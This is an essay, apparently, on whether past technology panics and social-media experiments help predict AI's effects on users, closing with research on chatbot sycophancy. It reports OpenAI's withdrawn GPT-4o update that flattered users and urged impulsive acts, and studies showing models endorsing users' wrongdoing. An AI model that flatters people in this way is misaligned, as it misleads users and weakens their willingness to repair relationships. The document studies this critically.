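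Orben, a psychologist, divides the cycle into four stages. First, people notice that children spend a lot of time on a new technology and link it to a wider change that already worries them. Politicians then take up the issue, which wins them favourable headlines, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no theory that connects the new technology with older ones. They usually ask first whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole, and only later study which content affects which children. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and the worry shifts to it. Orben named the cycle after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder uphill forever.

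Orben complains that research never settled whether these alarms were justified, so this history doesn't show that they were false. Parents stopped worrying about radio because television came along, without anyone having shown that radio was harmless. She also expects a seriously harmful technology to appear eventually, and wants researchers to be able to recognise it.

### Were the past alarms false, and does it matter?

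People have already used this history in arguments about AI. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, called the worry about generative AI a familiar "tech panic" and urged policymakers to hold off on new laws aimed at the technology until the hysteria had passed. People often argue more bluntly that because the panics about novels, radio and comics were all wrong, the panic about AI is wrong too.

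Inferring that the alarm over AI is false because alarms over earlier technologies were false is itself an argument from analogy. To pass Bartha's test, it needs some connection between an alarm being about a new medium and its being false. Orben's account suggests one, since people become alarmed for reasons that have little to do with danger, such as novelty and the rewards for politicians. But if people become alarmed about every popular new technology, harmful or not, their alarm is evidence of neither harm nor safety. Anyone who thought there was a 20% chance that chatbots would do serious damage should still think so after hearing that parents are frightened.

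The history could still tell us how often new technologies turn out to be harmful, though the answer depends on which ones we count. A simple formula called Laplace's rule of succession shows how much. If *h* of *n* past cases were harmful, and we had no idea beforehand how common harm was, then

chance that the next case is harmful = (*h* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Suppose that novels, radio, comics, television and video games were all harmless. The chance that the next technology will be harmful is then 1 ÷ 7, or about 14%, which is high for something that a large part of humanity uses. Adding cigarettes and leaded petrol, two products that spread widely and did enormous damage, raises the chance to 3 ÷ 9, or 33%. Neither product is a medium, but a person who fears that companion chatbots are habit-forming might think cigarettes a better comparison than comics. Neither percentage is very reliable,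 because each depends on a choice of cases that nobody can fully justify.

Even a list of new technologies written at the time can include one with surprising later effects. In 1935 Gruenberg, the director of the Child Study Association of America, wrote that parents had reacted to radio much as they had to earlier technologies such as films, the telephone, cheap paperbacks and the car. Of these, the car later became a leading cause of death among young people.

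Green and Armstrong ran into the same problem when they applied structured analogies to climate change. They described the situation as an "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming" and looked for similar cases. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), liked the general approach but found its execution "disturbingly flawed". The description alone could have skewed the results by leading people to think of other alarms. Describing the situation as a gas building up in the atmosphere would instead bring to mind the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Forecasters who call the current situation "the panic about AI" are doing much the same thing as Green and Armstrong.

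It is also hard to say how many of the old alarms were false, because few researchers measured the effects well. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro did so in 2008 for television's effect on test scores. American cities got television at different times in the 1940s and 1950s, partly because the government stopped granting new licences for several years. Whether a small child grew up with television therefore depended largely on where and when the child was born, and much less on the parents. Gentzkow and Shapiro compared pupils' test scores from 1965. Their best estimate was that each extra year of television before school raised later scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, too little to notice. They could rule out any harm larger than about 0.03 standard deviations per year.

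This is good evidence that early television didn't make children worse at school, but it doesn't rule out other harms. Two years earlier, Gentzkow had used the same differences between cities to study elections and found that television lowered voter turnout. He estimated that it explained between a quarter and a half of the fall in American turnout since the 1950s. The public argument about television that Orben describes was mostly about violence. People can be wrong about the harm they fear and miss another, and a list of true and false alarms would leave out the one they missed.

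### Choosing a precedent to fit a conclusion

With so many precedents, people can easily find one that supports what they already think. The standard examples come from foreign policy. Yuen Foong Khong concluded in 1992, as Green and Armstrong report, that most American decisions early in the Vietnam War were based on forecasts from analogies. According to a Rockefeller Foundation essay on AI metaphors, President Johnson's advisers argued in 1965 over whether Vietnam was more like Munich or Korea. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, so that comparison was an argument for escalation, while Korea was an example of a quagmire to avoid. Both comparisons misled people in different ways.

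It is hard to tell from the advisers' arguments whether thinking of Munich led them to conclude that America should fight, or whether they thought of Munich because they already wanted to fight. Khong held that the analogies did shape the decisions. But each precedent implied a policy, and an adviser who had already chosen that policy had no reason to look for another precedent.

Officials can also stop looking for comparisons too early even when they have no strong prior view. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine, Green and Armstrong write, it relied on the port of Milford Haven in Wales as the most similar site and considered no others. Stewart and Leschine pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes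 of crude oil. Forecasters who use social media to predict AI's effects have a similar problem, because researchers still disagree about what effects social media had.

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May studied decisions like these in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Their remedy was to write down the similarities and differences between the present case and the precedent before drawing any lesson. Structured analogies include this step, so Green and Armstrong's results give the advice some indirect support, though they didn't test the step separately.

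Listing the differences between a precedent and AI is most useful when people do it for the precedent they like best. Someone who cites comics to argue that the worry about chatbots is overblown would have to note that a comic ends after a few pages and can't reply to its reader. Someone who cites cigarettes would have to note that tobacco smoke damages the lungs of almost anyone who inhales enough of it, while a conversation can harm one person and help another. These differences don't refute either comparison, but they give the person making it something specific to check.

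### Is AI a normal technology?

The argument over which precedents to use is sharpest when people discuss AI as a whole. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expected it to transform the economy and society, but over decades, as people and organisations adapted to it. They also expected its harms to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality.

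The view of AI as a normal technology gives few predictions about people's minds and behaviour. In a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that powerful technologies from cars to social media have had unpredictable social effects because these come from complex interactions between technology and people. They noted that AI companions and the delusions encouraged by sycophantic chatbots had surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted hadn't appeared by then. People, including themselves, had warned of chatbot addiction and mental health problems by analogy with social media. But they argue that expecting some effect on mental health isn't the same as predicting which effect it will be and how to avoid it.

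Narayanan and Kapoor also give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who in 2021 described what he thought AI would be like in 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, as he later conceded. This is only one forecaster's record, but it suggests that knowing what an AI system can do isn't enough to predict how it will affect its users.

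Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, thinks "normal" is the wrong class. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI is so general, and in some ways so similar to a person, that people can start using it as easily as a lawyer consults a paralegal, so workers don't wait for their institutions to adopt it. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys asked about different things, but people also disagree about how much AI is already affecting anyone.

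The group objects mainly because it expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that past technologies will be of little use for predicting its effects. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, raises a similar worry. When machines took over physical work, people could move to mental work, and it isn't clear what they would turn to if machines took over that as well.

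The opposite complaint is that nothing could ever count against the claim that AI is different. *But AI is Different* (AgentMa, 2026) describes one version of this, "reference-class escape", in which the reply to any historical record is that a sufficiently intelligent future system would fall outside it. A reader of the post, Vivek S, answered that history is a fairly good guide to how quickly AI will spread but a poor one to whether it will automate all mental work, because AI has a clear way of doing that and electricity and television never did. This seems the right way to divide the question. A vague claim that AI is unprecedented can't support a forecast, but a specific difference with a known effect can outweigh a long record of other technologies.

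By November 2026 the dispute had narrowed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and want to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI's effects arrive. They have conceded less than it may seem, since the 2025 essay had already compared AI to electricity. The remaining dispute is mainly about how fast change will come and whether capability will eventually overcome the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies.

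Much of this has little bearing on how chatbots affect their users today. Those users get lonely, enjoy praise and put off difficult work, as radio listeners did in 1941, and a more capable model won't change that by itself. The critics' comparison with a paralegal also implies a different reference class rather than none. If people treat AI as they would an assistant or a friend, studies of how human advisers and flattering friends affect us may predict more of its effects than studies of television do.

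## What did social media do to its users, as far as experiments can show?

AI can't repeat an effect that social media never had. Bartha's test assumes that the older technology had the effect in question, and forecasts about AI often do the same. Raskin's forecast, for example, depends on social media having caused the harms he blames it for. Researchers have tested several such claims, mostly by paying people to leave a platform or by changing what they see on it. The results differ for mood and politics, so evidence that social media harms one isn't evidence that it harms the other.

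### Mood and mental health

The most direct way to test social media's effects is to have some people quit. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had a random group of Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They reported higher well-being than the people who stayed, and still used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

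Two of the economists, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, then ran a far larger version with researchers at Meta before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025). Under the partnership, Meta could not block publication. The team recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Both groups therefore knew the study was about quitting, which made it less likely that one would report feeling better just because the researchers seemed to expect it.

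Participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. On an index of the three answers, quitting Facebook improved people's mood by 0.060 standard deviations and quitting Instagram by 0.041. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the 61 outcomes they had planned to test.

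Some of the people paid to quit logged in anyway, so these figures include a correction:

effect of staying off = difference between the groups ÷ share of normal use that the payment removed

The payment removed about 87% of normal Facebook use. Dividing the difference between the groups, roughly 0.052 standard deviations, by 0.87 adjusts for this and gives about 0.060 standard deviations.

This effect is small and would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, more than four times as much. However, quitting an app is free, and the quitters stayed away for only five weeks longer than the comparison group.

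The experiment also compared Facebook and Instagram mostly with other apps, such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsers, rather than with life offline. About 29% of the Facebook users and 25% of the Instagram users gave the researchers usable records of the apps on their phones. In this group, people who quit Instagram spent as long on their phones as before, and people who quit Facebook moved about three-quarters of the freed time to other apps. If all of these apps lower people's mood equally, an experiment like this would find almost no effect on mood.

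The effect may also depend on age and sex. Quitting Instagram improved the mood of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 standard deviations, while the estimates for the other groups were less than half as large. This fits a common worry about Instagram, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison, and checking enough groups will turn up a few large differences by chance.

The best evidence of a larger effect comes from Facebook's first users. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges at different times before opening to the public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of student health, using a method similar to Gentzkow and Shapiro's for television. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index of poor mental health rose by 3 points at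 colleges that had just got Facebook and by 2 points at colleges that were still waiting. The 2 points reflect changes affecting all students, and the remaining point is the estimated effect of Facebook. The estimate is right only if the two sets of colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They compare this to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The effect was particularly large for students who lived off campus, were poorer or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about their peers' drinking, which people posted about at the time, but not about their peers' use of other drugs. Braghieri and colleagues conclude that Facebook probably hurt students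 by making it easier to compare their social lives unfavourably with everyone else's.

Several factors could explain why this effect is larger than the one from 2020. The students were young and had few similar sites to use instead. The method also captured what happens when a whole community joins. A person who quits Facebook alone still lives among people who use it, and may miss invitations and news as a result. Experiments that pay individuals to quit could therefore understate the harm a platform does to a group.

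The college result fits poorly with Raskin's account, though. Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook had no news feed during those years, so if it made students more depressed, it did so without any "curation AI" choosing posts to hold their attention. The study is among the strongest evidence that social media did any damage, but forecasters can't use it to argue that AI will damage mental health as feeds ranked by engagement did.

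### The dispute over teenagers

These studies covered adults and college students, but the public argument is mostly about younger teenagers. Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* that smartphones and social media transformed childhood in the early 2010s and caused an epidemic of mental illness, partly by cutting into sleep and time with friends. The timing fits his argument. Among Americans aged 18 to 23, for example, the number reporting a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Haidt and his supporters also doubt that any other change explains the rise equally well.

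The psychologist Christopher Ferguson, one of the critics, objects in *The Kids Are All Right Online* (2026) that graphs of this kind often cover a conveniently short period, and that rates of mental health symptoms rise and fall over the decades for reasons nobody has identified. Someone looking at a single rise can easily attribute it to whatever was new at the time.

This is a fair objection to the graphs, but it doesn't apply to the college study, which compared students at the same time in the same country. Braghieri and colleagues calculated that Facebook could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, though they warn that the calculation needs fairly strong assumptions. If it is roughly right, Facebook did serious damage, but other causes account for about three-quarters of the rise.

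Most of the other research compares people who use social media a lot with people who use it less. One review covered 226 studies of this kind. Allcott and colleagues tested the approach by applying the standard non-experimental methods to their own participants and comparing the results with those from the experiment. The non-experimental results were wrong, and not in a consistent direction, so readers apparently can't correct for the error by assuming that such studies always exaggerate the harm.

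People's own reports of how they spend their time can also mislead. In the 2018 experiment, participants' reports suggested that quitting Facebook freed a good deal of time for life offline. When the researchers recorded phone use in 2020, they found that most of the freed time went to other apps. Studies of teenagers that rely on self-reported screen time have the same weakness, and studies of chatbots can easily repeat it.

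In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Mansfield and colleagues (2025) appraised recent reviews of research on technology and young people's mental health. They argue that persistent flaws in this research led people to misunderstand the harms of social media, and that researchers should correct these flaws before large numbers of studies on AI and children appear. One common mistake is to look for a single cause. A 14-year-old who sleeps badly, argues with her parents and scrolls until 2 a.m. may be doing each of these partly because of the others.

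Australia's law barring under-16s from holding accounts on the major platforms has barely changed what children do since it took effect in December 2025, so it is not the much better test it seemed to be. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a study in the British Medical Journal that followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before the ban until three months after it began. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using the restricted platforms, many through their own accounts and others through fake accounts or those of friends and family. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds.

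Ferguson claims in his article's title that children are fine online, and in its subtitle that the ban "wasn't necessary and didn't work". The Australian figures are much better evidence that the ban didn't work than that it wasn't necessary, because a ban that most children ignore can't show whether leaving social media would help them. Suppose a ban got 15% of teenagers to quit, and each of them then felt 0.1 standard deviations better. The average teenager's mood would improve by only 0.015 standard deviations, which a survey of 408 people would have almost no chance of detecting.

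*Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reported in July that children's use of AI chatbots hadn't changed significantly. This is weak evidence about whether children turn to chatbots when they lose social media, because children who never left Instagram had nothing to replace.

According to *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026), parents, schools and the age of first use may matter as much as restricting access. But parents who make a child wait probably differ from other parents in many ways, and those differences could also explain any link between a later start and better mental health.

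Haidt's supporters can reasonably say that nobody has yet tested his main claim. If the harm comes from a whole class of 13-year-olds moving its social life online, an experiment that pays a few adults to quit won't detect it. But this also means Haidt lacks experimental evidence for a large effect on that age group. The existing studies make it fairly likely that social media does modest harm to young adults, especially young women, but they don't establish how much it harms younger teenagers. Anyone who forecasts that AI will cause "another" teenage mental health crisis is assuming that social media caused the first, which researchers still dispute.

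### Political opinions and hostility

Researchers call dislike of the other side affective polarisation, to distinguish it from disagreement on issues. In the 2018 experiment, quitting Facebook reduced an overall index of both, mostly because opinions on issues became less polarised, by 0.10 standard deviations. The people who quit also knew less about the news.

The 2020 experiment measured political outcomes as well as mood. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found that six weeks off Facebook or Instagram did not significantly change either kind of polarisation, turnout or people's belief that the election was legitimate. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a change of more than 0.04 standard deviations in that belief. This is striking because people often blame social media for the "Stop the Steal" movement, but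 the experiment only took individual users off Facebook and left the movement's organisers there.

People who quit Facebook took part in politics less, mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions. They scored 0.098 standard deviations lower on questions about recent news. They may also have become slightly better at recognising false stories, though this result was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes. Facebook seems to have given people more of both true and false information.

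Other experiments in the same project left people on the platforms and changed their feeds. Williams's *Scapegoating the Algorithm* describes three of them. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed Facebook users fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with one that put the newest posts first, and in a separate experiment removed reshared posts. People who got the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms, and people who saw no reshares saw much less political news. Political attitudes did not change measurably in any of the three experiments.

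Williams cautions that the experiments lasted about three months at most, covered only Meta's platforms, and took place after Meta had changed those platforms in response to political criticism.

Researchers have since found ways to alter people's feeds without a company's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, and Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, had volunteers install a browser extension that rearranged posts as they loaded. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid people to use one of X's two feeds.

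| Experiment | Platform and date | People | What changed | Length | Effect on hostility to the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | 4,965 | Ranked feed switched on or off | 7 weeks | None found |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | 1,256 | Fewer or more hostile political posts | 7 days, after 3 days of normal use | 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer, 2.5 colder with more |
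| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | 9,386 | Five rankings meant to reduce division or inform | Up to 6 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The degrees come from a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a group from 0 to 100. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and similar attitudes. Such posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. Cutting exposure to them by 91% made people a little warmer towards the other party, and less angry and sad while they scrolled. The change in emotions had disappeared by the final survey.

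Stray and colleagues tested milder changes over a longer period, such as promoting posts that both Democrats and Republicans would value. These changes had no effect on well-being, which is another reason to consider effects on mood separately from effects on politics.

Experiments that appear to disagree about whether social media polarises people have produced similar estimates. Allcott and colleagues estimated that quitting Facebook lowered affective polarisation by 0.031 standard deviations, which they describe as close to zero. Stray and colleagues estimated that their rankings lowered it by 0.027, which they describe as a reduction. The Facebook estimate was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so either change would undo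 roughly a year and a half of growth. Social media probably has a real but very small effect on one person's political hostility over a few weeks or months.

In the experiment on X, about a quarter of the participants had been using the feed that showed the newest posts first. When the researchers moved some of them to the ranked feed, their opinions became more conservative. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. Moving people from the ranked feed to the newest-first one did not change their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found that the likely reason is that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people began following the activists who wrote them and kept following them after the ranking was gone.

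The result on X weakens the case that feeds don't matter. Guess and colleagues saw no change when they turned off Facebook's ranking, but the ranking could have already affected users years earlier. On X, the ranked feed affected people's opinions about policy and current events, but gaining or losing it didn't change their dislike of the other party. People who had avoided the default feed may also react to it differently from most users.

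### Did feeds reward outrage or remove gatekeepers?

Social media could have a larger effect on society even if its effects on individuals are small, and there are two main accounts of what that effect might be. The better-known one is that feed ranking rewards outrage, which makes people think worse of their opponents.

Reducing hostile posts made people slightly warmer to the other side, so exposure to hostility seems to matter. It is less certain that ranking promotes hostile posts, because the evidence on engagement is mixed. Piccardi and colleagues found that people engaged more with political posts than with others, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. Stray and colleagues cite several studies in which toxic or divisive posts got more engagement. They also expect that changing a platform's ranking for everyone would reduce polarisation more than their experiment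 did, because people would have less to gain from posting outrage. An experiment on scattered volunteers can't test this, since it leaves that incentive unchanged.

The philosopher Dan Williams offers a different account in an essay republished by Public Seminar. Before the internet, editors and broadcasters decided which views reached a large audience. They kept out a lot of nonsense, but also opinions that were popular with the public and unpopular with educated professionals, especially on immigration and crime. Social media removed these gatekeepers. Williams thinks it mostly revealed opinions that people already held, which became respectable as politicians and audiences discovered how common they were. He thinks engagement ranking makes popular content worse but doesn't deserve most of the blame.

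Several findings fit this account. Joe Uscinski and colleagues analysed surveys and found no general rise in belief in conspiracy theories, though such theories are now much easier to see. Williams also cites two studies led by the economist Levi Boxell. One found that polarisation in the United States between 1996 and 2016 grew most among older people, who used social media least. The other found that affective polarisation fell over four decades in half of the 12 rich countries it compared, even as social media spread through all of them.

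The international comparison helps Williams less than it seems to, because editors lost control of public debate in those 12 countries too. It therefore counts against any simple claim that social media divides people, whether through ranking or through the loss of gatekeepers. He can answer that he is explaining the rise of populism, not hostility between parties. The experiments don't settle the matter either. Changing one person's feed had little effect, as he would expect. But both groups in an experiment live in the same country, with the same newly confident populist politicians, so they would look alike even if losing gatekeepers had changed the country.

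His account is therefore plausible but hard to test. The result from X is some evidence against it, because the algorithm itself shifted opinions there. Both accounts could also be partly true.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts for AI, however. If ranking for outrage did the damage, private conversations with a chatbot should divide people less than feeds did, while a feed that used better AI to predict reactions could be worse than today's. If the loss of gatekeepers did the damage, AI's effect depends on who decides what people get to read. A handful of companies decide how the most popular chatbots answer, which gives them some of the power that editors used to have. This is why Williams expects chatbots to move influence back towards experts. A model that anyone can download and retrain would have the opposite effect, even if its answers were polite.

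### Which social media?

The studies above also disagree because "social media" has meant several different products. The researcher danah boyd argues that it is no longer accurate to call the platforms social, because most users now scroll without posting and mainly see professional creators picked by an algorithm. She proposes the name "parasocial media" in an essay in *Social Media + Society*, which Mishra summarises in *From Spectator to Specimen*. Psychologists have used "parasocial" since 1956 for the feeling of knowing someone on television who doesn't know you.

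The students in the college study looked up people they might meet at lunch. By 2020, Facebook users were reading a ranked mixture of posts, of which about 6% concerned politics, and Meta has reduced the political share since then. On X in 2023, the ranked feed added posts from accounts that users hadn't chosen to follow. Someone who says that AI will affect people "as social media did" could mean any of these experiences, which probably hurt people in different ways, if at all. A feed of strangers' videos shows users few classmates to compare themselves with. It may encourage comparison with influencers instead, but we can't learn from the college study whether that is better or worse.

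boyd's description also affects which comparisons with AI seem natural. Mishra sees chatbots as the next step after influencers, a one-sided relationship in which the other party isn't even a person. That seems a reasonable starting point if the source is today's TikTok or Instagram, where people mostly watch alone. It would have made little sense for the Facebook of 2005, which students used to keep track of each other.

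TikTok probably fits boyd's description best, and it is the app many parents have in mind when they worry about AI. None of the experiments described here changed TikTok's feed or paid anyone to stop using it.

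## What carries over from social media to AI?

The experiments on social media found small effects on adults' mood and politics, and few of them studied younger teenagers or TikTok. Forecasters therefore have no large, well-measured harm that they can expect AI to repeat. Comparing causes is more promising, because a forecast based on a shared cause doesn't require chatbots to resemble feeds. Outsiders know a good deal about how social media companies tuned their products, made money and treated researchers, and they can check whether AI companies do the same.

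### How users' reactions turn into flattery

When a company adjusts a feed or a chatbot based on users' reactions, the product gets better at winning those reactions, whether or not this is good for the users. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), the computer scientist Kristina Lerman calls this gap between what wins reactions and what is good for users "functional misalignment". She argues that it occurs in feeds because quick, emotional responses are more common and easier to predict than considered judgments. Someone may watch a video of a street fight to the end and then wish they hadn't, but the platform records only that they watched. The algorithm then shows them more fights, they watch some, and those views become data for further recommendations.

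In a chatbot, the loop runs through training, when the company scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

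Suppose a woman asks an AI model whether she was right to skip her sister's wedding over an old quarrel. In this example, with invented numbers, a candid reply scores 0.80 for quality and has a 0.50 chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.60 for quality and has a 0.90 chance. If quality gets 80% of the weight in training and the thumbs-up gets 20%, the candid reply scores 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.74, and the flattering one scores 0.66. If quality gets only 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The model will then learn to flatter users, even though the engineers may have wanted only to listen to them more.

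| Step | Social feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What the company records | Likes, comments, minutes watched | Paid raters' choices between answers, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down |
| How this becomes a score | Weighted average of predicted reactions | Mixed with signals for accuracy and safety |
| What the score changes | Which existing posts appear first | How the model words new replies |
| When it takes effect | Each time someone opens the feed | When the company releases a newly trained model |
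| What users get more of | Posts that people react to | Replies that people approve of |

The loops differ most in the second row. A feed's score usually includes only engagement, while a chatbot's score also includes accuracy, which can limit flattery. Lerman's complaint about quick reactions also applies less to paid raters, who have time to compare two answers before choosing. But raters don't have to live with the advice, and they never find out whether the sisters made up.

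A feed learns about each user separately, so it can show fights mainly to people who watch them, while training that makes a chatbot more flattering affects everyone who uses it, including people who never wanted flattery. This difference is shrinking as chatbots remember more about their users, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

The comparison with social media feeds supports the prediction that chatbots will tend to flatter people unless their makers work against it, but it doesn't establish whether flattery harms anyone.

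### The withdrawn update

OpenAI accidentally tested the first part of this forecast on 24 April 2025, when it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, staff changed the instructions that the model receives in every conversation. The next day they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

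The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to how recent the data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, much as in the wedding example. This was an early assessment. Because the engineers changed several things at once, we can't tell how much the ratings signal contributed.

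We may learn more from OpenAI's decision to release the update than from how it trained the model. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have supported their view. It trusted the users' ratings and launched, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Social media companies also find long-term satisfaction hard to measure.

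OpenAI corrected the mistake within days, which suggests that companies have some control over how much their models flatter users. But this case was unusually obvious. If a model became slightly more agreeable with each update, people might never be alarmed enough to withdraw it.

### What flattering advice does to people

The best evidence on how common flattery is, and how it affects people, comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 language models 11,587 prompts and measured how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

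endorsement rate = replies that explicitly endorse ÷ (replies that explicitly endorse + replies that explicitly don't)

When people asked for personal advice, human advisers endorsed their actions 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more. The paper's chart appears to show this as percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. If it means 48% more than 39%, they were at about 58%. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people had asked whether they behaved badly and the community had decided that they did. The Decoder describes one question from someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

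The exact rates depend on some debatable choices. The formula leaves out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action, which for personal advice left a median of 885 out of 3,027 replies per model. Cheng and colleagues also picked Reddit posts where the community had blamed the poster, so the human rate was 0% by design. Anyone who sometimes disagreed with Reddit would have exceeded it. Still, a model that clears the user in half of these cases is lenient.

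The figures are also getting old. According to a preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the tests between March and August 2025, on models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several that anyone can download. Their version of GPT-4o dated from November 2024, so the withdrawn update didn't inflate the results. Companies have released many newer models since then, but Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) still relied on these figures in a November 2026 commentary, *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*. The prompts are public, so researchers could repeat the test on current models. Until they do, we can't assume that the rates have stayed the same.

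Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, randomly giving each participant either a flattering reply or a disapproving one. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The last two columns give the average rating after flattery minus the average after disapproval.

| What participants did | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
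|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined a dispute and read a reply in a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined a dispute and read a reply labelled as human or as AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The third experiment is the most realistic and found the smallest effects, a 25% rise in certainty and a 10% fall in willingness to repair. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

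Neither a friendly tone nor the adviser's label as AI or human made a detectable difference to these effects. People trusted advice less when they thought it came from AI, but it swayed them just as much. Those who saw the adviser as objective were swayed more. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", whereas readers of a partisan Facebook post know that the writer has taken a side.

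The experiments' main weakness is the lack of a neutral group. In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and the other to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results therefore measure the difference between the effects of flattery and condemnation. If the two chatbots moved people equally far in opposite directions, flattery alone raised certainty by only about half a point in these conversations. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval, which suggests that a neutral adviser is hard to build.

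Participants in the live conversations also chose ambiguous conflicts, so some of those who became more certain may have been right. The researchers asked about intentions right after a single conversation, and nobody knows how long the effect of one flattering conversation lasts, so these results can't be compared with the effect of quitting Facebook for several weeks.

Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to return to the flattering chatbot. This preference seems modest, given that the other chatbot condemned them. But if most raters slightly prefer the flattering answer, a model trained on their choices may learn to give it nearly every time.

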